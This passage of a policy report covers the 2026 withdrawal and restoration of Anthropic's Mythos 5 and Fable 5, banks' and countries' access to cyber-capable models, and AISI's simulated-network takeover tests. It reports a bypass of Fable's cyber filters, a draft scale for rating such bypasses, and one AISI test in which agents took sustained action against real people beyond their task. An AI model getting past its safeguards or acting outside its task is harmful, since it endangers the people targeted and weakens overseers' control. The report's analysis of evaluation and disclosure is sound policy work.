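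If Anthropic's results are right, recalling Fable kept little from a Chinese intelligence officer, who could have got the same help from Kimi. But Anthropic compared the models only on the flaws in one report. An official who learned that a friendly company had got past the filters within three days of the launch could reasonably wonder what a hostile intelligence service would manage in three months. Anthropic says that perfect protection is probably impossible. It would have been fair to ask for a pause of a few days to check, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to refuse. However, a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved it.

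The bypass is a poor explanation for the recall of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past and went only to partners Anthropic had vetted. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate government concern that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telephone company, was too closely linked to China. That would have been a reason to remove that partner, but not to recall the model from all of them. If the aim was to give the government time to strengthen its own systems, taking the model away from the people testing those systems made little sense.

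### What defenders lost

Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos because their permission came through Glasswing. Another person thought the agency might still have earlier versions under separate arrangements. (The official also said that Senator Warner had misunderstood what the NSA's director told him about classified systems.)

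Glasswing partners had used Mythos 5 for three days at most, so they had little time to build around it. The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and at least some partners kept the older Mythos Preview. Cisco and Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, confirmed this to Bloomberg. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, heard that it would not get access after all.

Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept Preview. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* describes a pattern in which American security firms kept access and a European agency was left out. Three organisations are too few to establish a pattern, but the decision was clearly Anthropic's, since nothing in the letter required any partner to lose Preview.

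Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, so anyone could fall back on Opus 4.8. Some partners, such as Cisco, also belonged to OpenAI's programme. The public accounts do not record which partners switched to which models, or how long it took.

Nobody has published a measure of how much harm the withdrawal did. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government, saying it had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the halt gave defenders less time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. Epoch AI's monthly counts of published flaws would not show a two-week gap in searching, because companies often publish a flaw weeks after finding it. Anthropic could come closest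 to measuring the harm by comparing how many flaws its partners confirmed per week before, during and after the withdrawal.

Anthropic's reply to the government also bears on how much defenders lost. If weaker models could do most of what they needed, they lost little. The executives' letter assumes that the newest model was much better. Both can be true, since many models can handle simple flaws like those in Amazon's report but few can manage long chains of attack. A hospital's software supplier could probably have checked its own code tolerably well with Opus 4.8 for 19 days. A red team trying to break into a classified network would have missed Mythos 5 more, unless it still had Preview.

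### The approved list

On 26 June Lutnick allowed the organisations named in an annex to a second letter to use Mythos 5 again. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100, including many of the largest American companies, and Semafor reported that government agencies were also included. About 200 organisations had been in Glasswing. Lutnick did not explain how he chose the organisations, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* (2026), and he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

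For those few days, the Commerce Department took over the decision that Anthropic had been making since April. It gave even less explanation than Anthropic had in early June, when the company published its test of 100 million people.

The exemption covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic itself. A French engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a French bank could not. This rule was much more practical than the one of 12 June, because Anthropic knows which organisation holds an account even when it doesn't know who is using it. If the first letter had exempted existing Glasswing members while officials reviewed them one by one, the NSA's red teams and the American partners would not have had to lose the model. Commerce could still have removed the partner it was worried about.

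On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did this because the administration had asked it to, and no licence letter was needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that he did not think the process was the best one.

### What Anthropic promised, and who can hold it to that

The controls ended after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, takes these terms from Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic published four broader commitments that day:

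- Government testers will get early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas that matter for national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's staff will work beside them.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and will take part in the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government a "significant" amount of computing power for testing.
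- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Only the Commerce Department has an obvious way to enforce Anthropic's commitments. Lutnick wrote that it could bring back the controls if Anthropic failed to meet them or if circumstances changed. But the commitments contain few figures to check. Anthropic could give testers its next model a week before release, when they had hoped for a month, without breaking any stated promise. If Commerce decided that Anthropic had broken one, its remedy would be to restrict the models again, which would hurt customers as well as the company. A smaller penalty, such as a fine for late reporting, would be easier to use and therefore a more credible threat, but it would need a law.

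Glasswing's partners, ordinary customers and foreign governments cannot enforce the commitments. Members of Congress can ask questions, and when they did in July, Kessler told them that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the June order. The order promises no compulsory licensing, but a developer that reads Kessler's remark may well conclude that the route is not really voluntary. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic also wants binding rules that apply equally to all leading developers, and said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and open process set out in law.

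The settlement slightly inconvenienced ordinary users. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

### A scale for rating bypasses

In June, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published the draft in July. It rates each bypass from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

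A reviewer scores the bypass on four criteria and adds up the points: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can learn the technique. The reviewer may then raise the rating, for example if no repair is possible soon, but may not lower it.

The first question is whether the bypass gives an attacker anything new. If it doesn't, the rating is 0 and the scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software component. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe, but the same bypass would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

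Under this rule, Amazon's finding would presumably score 0 if Anthropic's tests are right. The draft thus makes Anthropic's argument from June the first step of its method. The argument is sound, since a filter that withholds what everyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But the score depends heavily on who picks the tools for comparison and who runs the tests, and the draft specifies neither. If the developer does the scoring, it has a reason to find that other models can do the same. CAISI could score the serious cases instead. The draft also doesn't specify what rating would justify a recall, which is what the government and Anthropic disagreed about.

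Anthropic opened a channel through which anyone can report a bypass of Fable's cyber safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel because researchers need not sign a secrecy agreement and may tell other developers about the same technique. But Anthropic does not pay for the reports, the channel covers only cyber bypasses, and most other developers exclude bypasses from their reporting schemes altogether. If such a channel had existed in early June, Amazon might still have gone to the White House, but there would have been a record of what it told Anthropic and when.

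### Keeping a service that others can switch off

A defender can lose access to a model because the developer withdraws it, as Anthropic may do with any account in its verification programme. A government can also order the developer to stop providing it, as happened to foreign users in June. American users lost access too, because Anthropic could not obey the order without cutting them off. They had nobody obvious to complain to, since the government had not asked for their removal and Anthropic had no quick way to avoid it.

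Signing up with a second developer protects against the first of these losses but much less against the others. OpenAI is subject to the same laws, and it limited GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. An older model is a useful backup because the letter covered only two models, though a broader letter could have included older ones. An open-weight model on the defender's own machines would have kept running.

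A fallback also has to work when the main model is withdrawn. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to companies, advises them to find every internal tool that calls the suspended models, including tools that adopt the newest model automatically. A hospital whose software supplier had such a tool could have been relying on Fable without knowing it. The firm adds that companies that switch models may need to recheck data handling, promises to customers and industry rules. Those checks take longer than changing a model's name in a settings file, so a power company would do well to finish them for a second model before it needs one.

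Anthropic could also prepare for another order like the one of 12 June by having each organisation in its higher access tiers keep a list of its users' nationalities. The user limits on those tiers are low enough to make this practical, and Anthropic could then obey the order without cutting off everyone in them. But the security teams' foreign members, some of whom may know the systems best, would still lose access, and the lists would not help Anthropic sort Fable's millions of public users by nationality. An order that names organisations, as the one of 26 June did, would let foreign team members keep their access. For a public model, the government would have to give the developer more than 90 minutes to comply.

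## Banks and their supervisors

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. None of these banks was on Anthropic's public list of partners. JPMorganChase was on the list, but its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could not attend.

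*Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed on television that Bessent and Powell had met the bank CEOs. People familiar with the discussion told Bloomberg that Powell attended because the danger was to the financial system as a whole, and that the meeting had nothing to do with the government's dispute with Anthropic. Bessent and Powell could urge the banks to check their defences, but Anthropic decided which banks could use Mythos to do it.

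### Which banks had the model

Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said on 1 May that banks of all sizes were worried about access to Mythos (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). In Britain, Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were among the banks asking for it (O'Donoghue, *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, 2026). On 16 April Anthropic's UK head said that British financial institutions would get the model within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). But at the end of May Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that British banks still had not worked out access. The White House's objection to a wider release, reported in late April, may explain the delay, though neither Anthropic nor the government has confirmed this.

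By July very few banks in Britain had Mythos, and most of those were branches or subsidiaries of American banks, a government AI adviser told Reuters. The big British banks did not have a date for getting access.

OpenAI filled some of the gap. It offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to Lloyds, Nationwide and HSBC, while NatWest and Santander already had it through existing agreements, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the two companies' models performed about equally well in simulated attacks. A British bank with OpenAI's model was therefore probably not much worse off than an American one with Mythos.

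| Banks | What is publicly known about their access |
|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | Mythos Preview from the launch in April |
| Other large US banks | A few apparently had Mythos by July, since their British operations did |
| Large British banks | No date for Mythos in July. At least five could use GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Euro-area banks | No bank has publicly confirmed having Mythos. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to financial firms in the EU |
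| Smaller banks | No announced members of Glasswing. Since October they have been able to apply to Anthropic's verification programme |

Information about the euro area is especially limited. Deutsche Bank would not discuss individual suppliers or models with S&P Global in May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September but not the newer 5.1. ENISA's access does not give any bank the right to use the model.

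Banks of any size can now apply, though tests on systems that move money between banks still require Anthropic's top tier. No supervisor appears to have published how many banks got in, so the table may understate access in December.

Thomas Vartanian, who runs the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center, told Kutler and Weldon that banks will have to work out whether the legal standard of reasonable care now requires a tool like Mythos. If a court ruled that it did, a bank could be liable for not using a product that the developer had refused to sell it.

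### From one supplier's flaw to forty banks

Banks buy much of their technology from the same companies. Dozens of banks may use one supplier's core-banking software (the program that keeps the accounts), connect to the same payment system and rent computers from the same few cloud companies.

Suppose forty banks use one supplier's payment gateway, a program that checks incoming payment messages and passes them on to the accounts. The supplier built it partly from an open-source component that reads attached files, and this component is missing the same length check as our invented router.

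1. On Monday morning the component's maintainer publishes a fix. An attacker compares the new code with the old and, with a capable model's help, has a working exploit by evening.
2. The supplier needs until Thursday to build the fix into its gateway and test it.
3. Each bank then tests the new gateway before installing it, because a faulty update can stop payments too. The quickest bank finishes on Friday and the slowest a week later.
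4. On Wednesday, before any bank has the patch, the attacker sends a malformed file to one bank and takes control of its gateway. The same file works on the other 39.
5. Three banks notice intruders. The other 37 can't tell whether they are next, so they disconnect their gateways. An employer that banks with any of the forty can't pay its staff, including those who have accounts elsewhere.

The speed of the first step is realistic. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, estimates in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the time defenders can count on before an attack has shrunk from weeks to hours. If the stoppage lasted several days, a bank waiting for incoming money might be unable to pay what it owed, and people might start to doubt that it was solvent.

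Failures at shared suppliers are already common, though most have been mild. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29 percent began with a failure at a supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption, and only about a tenth were cyberattacks. In October 2025 a cloud outage affected many financial firms in Britain, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. These figures show how widely banks share suppliers, but they predate Mythos and can't show how often attackers will exploit that.

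Giving Mythos to all forty banks would not necessarily have prevented the hypothetical attack. The gateway's code belongs to the supplier, and a bank may not have the source code or permission to search it for flaws. The supplier could have searched it once for all the banks. Broadridge, whose software much of the finance industry uses, joined Glasswing in June and said it would examine its own systems.

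The gap between large and small banks may therefore matter less for shared software than the bankers' complaints suggest. A small bank that buys nearly all its software has little code of its own to search and depends more on whether its suppliers have a good model and respond quickly. A large bank with decades of its own code loses more by waiting. But every bank sets up its connections and passwords in its own way, and no supplier can test that setup for it.

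### What supervisors asked banks to do

Bank supervisors can give orders to banks but have little direct power over AI developers. Most of the instructions supervisors issued in 2026 were therefore for banks to repair their systems faster.

The European Central Bank (ECB) set the clearest deadline. On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to the heads of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) asked each bank for a plan by 31 October, including the names of those responsible, the funding and the dates. The plans had to cover faster patching, better detection of intruders and checks on suppliers. To free up staff, the ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on banks' technology risks from September to February.

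Buch reminded the banks that they remain fully accountable for risks from services they outsource. This gives them a reason to press their suppliers, but a small customer of our gateway company can do little else. It can't patch the gateway itself, and switching to another might take a year.

Faster patching also carries risks. In its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the ESRB noted that a bank facing many critical patches at once may have to choose between staying exposed and testing them less. A poorly tested patch can cause an outage without any attack, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024. The ESRB knew of no fully effective way to contain the danger to the financial system as a whole.

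British authorities moved from reassurance to warning within a month. On 22 April, an industry group convened by the Bank of England called the sector "prepared" (Bloomberg, *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026). On 15 May, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told firms to plan for models whose cyber skills were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The April statement is weak evidence of readiness, because few British banks could have tested such a model on their own systems by then.

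Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries. The board warned that the models could sharply increase cyber risk, and it stressed the importance of patching (MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models*). Bailey argued that banks are too closely connected across borders for each country to deal with the problem alone. In the United States, Bowman praised the April meeting and said in May that the Federal Reserve was still considering how to supervise banks' handling of such tools.

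India's securities regulator, SEBI, considered the risks of using the models as well as the risks of attack. It set up a task force in May, citing concerns about data confidentiality and the reliability of the models' output, according to The Tech Portal. Both concerns are reasonable, because a stock exchange that uses a model to search its trading system for weak points may leave a foreign company holding a description of them, and the exchange's engineers have to check any false alarms.

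The ESRB went further on access than the other authorities. It called for measures to give the EU and its member states timely access to new models, and warned that limiting access to certain kinds of institution or certain countries would fragment the EU's single market in finance. It was also concerned about small banks, because licences and specialist staff cost them about as much as they cost large banks, and it suggested that banks extend their existing joint security schemes to cover the new models. However, the warning gave banks no right to use the models, and Anthropic was not obliged to respond to it.

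### Direct oversight of suppliers

The closest legal tool lets financial authorities oversee critical third parties, which are suppliers so important to many financial firms that their failure could harm the financial system. The EU has this power under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Britain has a similar regime under a 2023 law.

In the EU, three agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets choose the suppliers together. They start with the registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts, which show who supplies whom (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025). They then assess how important each supplier is to the financial system, whether it supports critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. A supplier can object before the final decision. The agencies' first list has 19 suppliers, including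 cloud companies, data centres, network operators and makers of financial software (Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025)).

In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties, usually after a financial regulator recommends one. According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, the supplier has three months to argue its case, and the Treasury then has up to three months to decide. It also tells the supplier which of its services are subject to the most detailed rules.

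A designated supplier in Britain must test how well its service would withstand serious disruption, assess its own compliance, and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected customers. Regulators can also order a review by an outside expert, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains. In the EU, a lead overseer examines the supplier's risk management and makes recommendations, and the ECB informs banks of the relevant risks.

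A bank must still plan how it would leave a supplier that has been designated. DORA requires contracts with technology suppliers, designated or not, to cover matters such as incident notices, inspections, continuity, the return of data and the right to terminate. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, a law-firm analysis, explains that AI developers will meet the EU's rules mainly through these contracts. For example, if our gateway supplier used a model to screen payments, a bank could demand to know what would happen if that model went offline.

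Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on either list as of December 2026. In July, Britain designated Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as critical third parties (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026). In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Google develops AI models, but Britain designated it as a cloud supplier, and the oversight covers only specific services.

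This distinction matters because banks can rent AI models through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud, for instance, has documentation for Mythos 5.2. Regulators may be able to ask Amazon whether the computers running the model would survive a power failure, but that would not give them a say in Anthropic's filters or in which customers Anthropic approves.

### Would designation have changed anything?

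If Britain had designated Anthropic before April 2026 and included its flaw-finding service, the company would have had to rehearse serious disruptions and, when it withdrew Mythos 5 in June on the American government's orders, report the interruption to British regulators and affected firms. A good rehearsal might have revealed that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. The company might have prepared an older model as a fallback, but it would still have had to obey the American order.

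Designation would not have changed the order in which banks got the model. The British rules concern the resilience of services that a supplier already provides to financial firms. A bank that Anthropic has turned away receives no service, so the regulator has nothing to examine. The EU's method relies on registers of contracts, so a developer that supplied three banks and refused three thousand would be recorded as having only three customers and would look unimportant.

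A flaw-finding model probably would not meet the British test, even for the banks that have it. The test includes whether disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system (HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026)). A bank can still make payments without Mythos, and many could turn to OpenAI's models. A model would be much more likely to meet the test if dozens of banks used it to approve payments or run customer accounts, since a failure could then stop services within minutes.

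Banks are moving toward dependence on private AI developers. A Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53 percent of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The figure covers AI from any outside supplier, so it does not measure how many banks would be in trouble if Anthropic or OpenAI failed.

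Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the Treasury designate AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. In July it welcomed the first four designations and said specific AI firms might also need to be designated as banks use more AI (Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*). Designation would let regulators ask a developer directly which financial services relied on it, what would happen if it withdrew a model, and how much warning customers would get. At present each bank must ask for itself, and a small bank may not get an answer.

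The Treasury, however, wants to keep the number of designations small and limit them to the most systemic services. Regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). They would also need staff who understand the models, and the American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* cites experts who think central banks and financial regulators are well behind the industry in using AI. A foreign developer with more demand than it can meet might also respond to new duties by serving British banks last.

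These are good reasons not to designate a developer merely because its model is powerful, but they are weaker once many banks rely on the same model for everyday services. The British procedure can take six months, so regulators should start collecting the evidence before banks become that reliant.

Fair access would need a different law. A duty to supply every bank at once would put the model in banks with poor account security, where a criminal could steal access to it. Supervisors know more about banks' security than Anthropic does, because they inspect banks and keep lists of weaknesses that the banks have yet to fix. They could advise the developer on which banks are ready and which would cause the most harm if attackers got in first. The developer would have to give up some discretion, and the supervisor would share the blame if a bank it had recommended misused the model.

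Supervisors can do something about shared software without a new law. The European Supervisory Authorities have begun asking designated suppliers how they are handling the new models and expect to examine this in 2027, according to their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). The agencies could ask each supplier whether it has searched its products with a strong model, how many serious flaws remain unpatched, and how long its slowest customer takes to install a fix. British regulators could put the same questions to Broadridge, which has had access to Mythos through Glasswing and now falls under their direct oversight.

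## Countries without a leading AI developer, and the models they could use instead

The fifty top-ranked AI models all come from the United States and China, which together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) takes these figures from an American think tank's index. A bank supervisor in Frankfurt or a grid operator in Chennai must therefore either get the strongest models for finding security flaws from a foreign company, under a foreign government's rules, or use weaker ones.

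### The European Commission's five months of talks

In April, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only body outside the United States publicly known to have access to Mythos Preview. The European Commission publicly pressured Anthropic in response. On 7 May its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Anthropic had to be transparent and reduce any risks from its services, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). By then, Commission officials had met the company four or five times.

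OpenAI was quicker to cooperate with the EU than Anthropic was. The EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, so European officials also had to negotiate with Washington.

In late May, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reports that the two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model. Access was a sensible point to negotiate, because Anthropic's computers would produce the list of the agency's weak points.

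US export controls in June interrupted the talks, and ENISA did not receive a model until September, when it got Mythos 5 rather than the newer Mythos 5.1. Neither side appears to have announced an upgrade since, although Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted customers in November.

ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra could break into a well-protected simulated network without help, at least with its safeguards off. Having a second supplier probably mattered more to ENISA than the missing version of Mythos.

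The Commission also gained legal powers during the talks. Since August, its AI Office can evaluate a model, ask for access to do so and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). But these powers are for checking that developers obey European law. They don't entitle a Spanish power company to use Mythos to search its control software for flaws, and restricting the model would only make it harder for the company to get access.

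### India's unnamed members and Britain's testers

India had no known member of Glasswing at first. Some Indian organisations have joined since, but nobody has named them, so an Indian hospital can't tell whether the model has reached the companies that run the country's payments or its power grid. The best-documented Indian user, the Jaipur email company Data Ingenious, got access through Anthropic's application form instead, and announced in November that it had Mythos 5.2. If ENISA still has only Mythos 5, this medium-sized company has a newer model than the agency for which the Commission negotiated all summer.

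The Indian government supports models such as Sarvam, which works in Indian languages and serves health and education. India also has a supercomputer built with Emirati money and American chips. These are useful, but none was designed to find security flaws in telephone exchanges.

Britain has no leading developer of its own either, since Google's parent company owns London-based DeepMind. But developers gave a British government body, AISI, early access to their models. AISI has measured models' cyber skills since 2023, and it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April, when most British companies had no prospect of using the model. British officials could therefore base their warnings on their own tests, while the Commission was still asking Anthropic for a full picture of the risks.

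Early testing has not led to early use of Mythos, and the big British banks still had no date for getting access in July. AISI's own access is not secure either. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1.

A country that wants to copy AISI also needs to be able to contain the models it tests. During one of AISI's cyber tests, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI reported this in August and then paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of its work around 1 October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

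### Why access might count as national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, wrote their paper in August, after the Americans had lifted the June controls. They base their argument on the AI that attackers already have. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group working for the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to target about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though only a few break-in attempts succeeded and the operators had to weed out results the agent had invented. Such groups can rent a model through an ordinary account or download an open-weight one.

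On this argument, defenders need tools of similar strength, and in June a foreign government took away the best ones without notice. A country's defenders can therefore lose their tools while its attackers carry on as before.

Satellite navigation is the paper's best historical parallel. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, even though it had been allied with the United States for decades. But Europe could afford satellites, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski expect training a single leading model to cost one to three billion dollars by late 2027, and the cost to rise every year. They conclude that almost no country can afford to train such models.

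They also consider whether June was an exception, given that the controls lasted less than three weeks. They argue that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried. The letter that ended the controls supports this view, since the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring them back.

The paper's argument is weaker on how urgent the problem is. It accepts that most successful attacks still rely on basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so losing access to the best model would do most of its harm later. It even says that AI does not yet let attackers into organisations whose basic security is sound. AISI's December test, described below, weakens that claim.

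### What the tests ask a model to do

How much a country is set back by losing access to Mythos depends on how good the next-best model is. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model doesn't have to find the flaws, only turn each one into an attack. It earns credit at each stage, from crashing the program to running commands of the attacker's choice.

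The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, tests persistence. The model starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no defenders, tripping an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers deliberately included a route to full takeover.

In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran both tests on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Officials had told CAISI in June to pause its public reports, but it still published on Chinese models. The table combines results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with AISI's April results, which AppSec Adventures summarised in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The US average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s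 Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Model | ExploitBench score | Full exploits, out of 41 | Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | – | 16 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | – | – | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (June) | 24% | 0 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July) | 32% | 0 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
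| Strongest US models in July, average | 76.2% | 20 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

A dash means these accounts give no figure. The July assessment reports the American results as averages and doesn't name the models in its text, so it gives no separate ExploitBench score for Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had found the two about equally good in simulated attacks.

### Why published scores seem to disagree

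Kimi K3 scores 32 percent on ExploitBench, which gives credit for the early stages of an exploit, but the model failed to complete one 41 times out of 41. For a defender who wants to confirm that a flaw is real, the score is more useful than the failure count, because a crash is often enough evidence. Someone who has to prove to a doubtful software maker that an attack would work needs a complete exploit.

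The takeover counts can also mislead. With one success in ten against three in ten, Kimi K3 looks close to Mythos Preview, but results from so few attempts could easily be luck. The average step is less affected by chance, and on that measure Kimi K3 is level with Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. The American models in the table also ran without some of their safeguards, so they would do less for ordinary customers than they did in these tests.

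Estimates of the gap in months differ for similar reasons. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Both ends of the newer range come from comparisons with GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, though a real attack, or a realistic rehearsal of one, is more like the network test.

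The substitutes are cheaper to run. At advertised rates, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. A ministry could therefore run DeepSeek's model about seventy times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs would help it search a lot of code for simple errors, but they wouldn't help with a step where the model always gets stuck.

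### The December result

AISI spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network belongs to a fictional company with secret research, and a model has to gain administrator control of the research systems. Corporate, management and research systems are separate, internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and the machines have automatic protection. AISI did not deliberately build in a route through the network.

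On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, including 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped to find the PHP flaws in August, failed every time. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

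The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models' safeguards were off, no human security team was watching, and one of Windows' main password defences was switched off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines sooner than AISI had intended. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

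AISI has not reported a Zero Energy result for any open-weight model. Kimi K3 would very probably fail, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely despite ranking near the top of the general league tables in July. If so, a country relying on Kimi K3 could not rehearse the kind of attack that the leading models can now carry out.

### The software around the model

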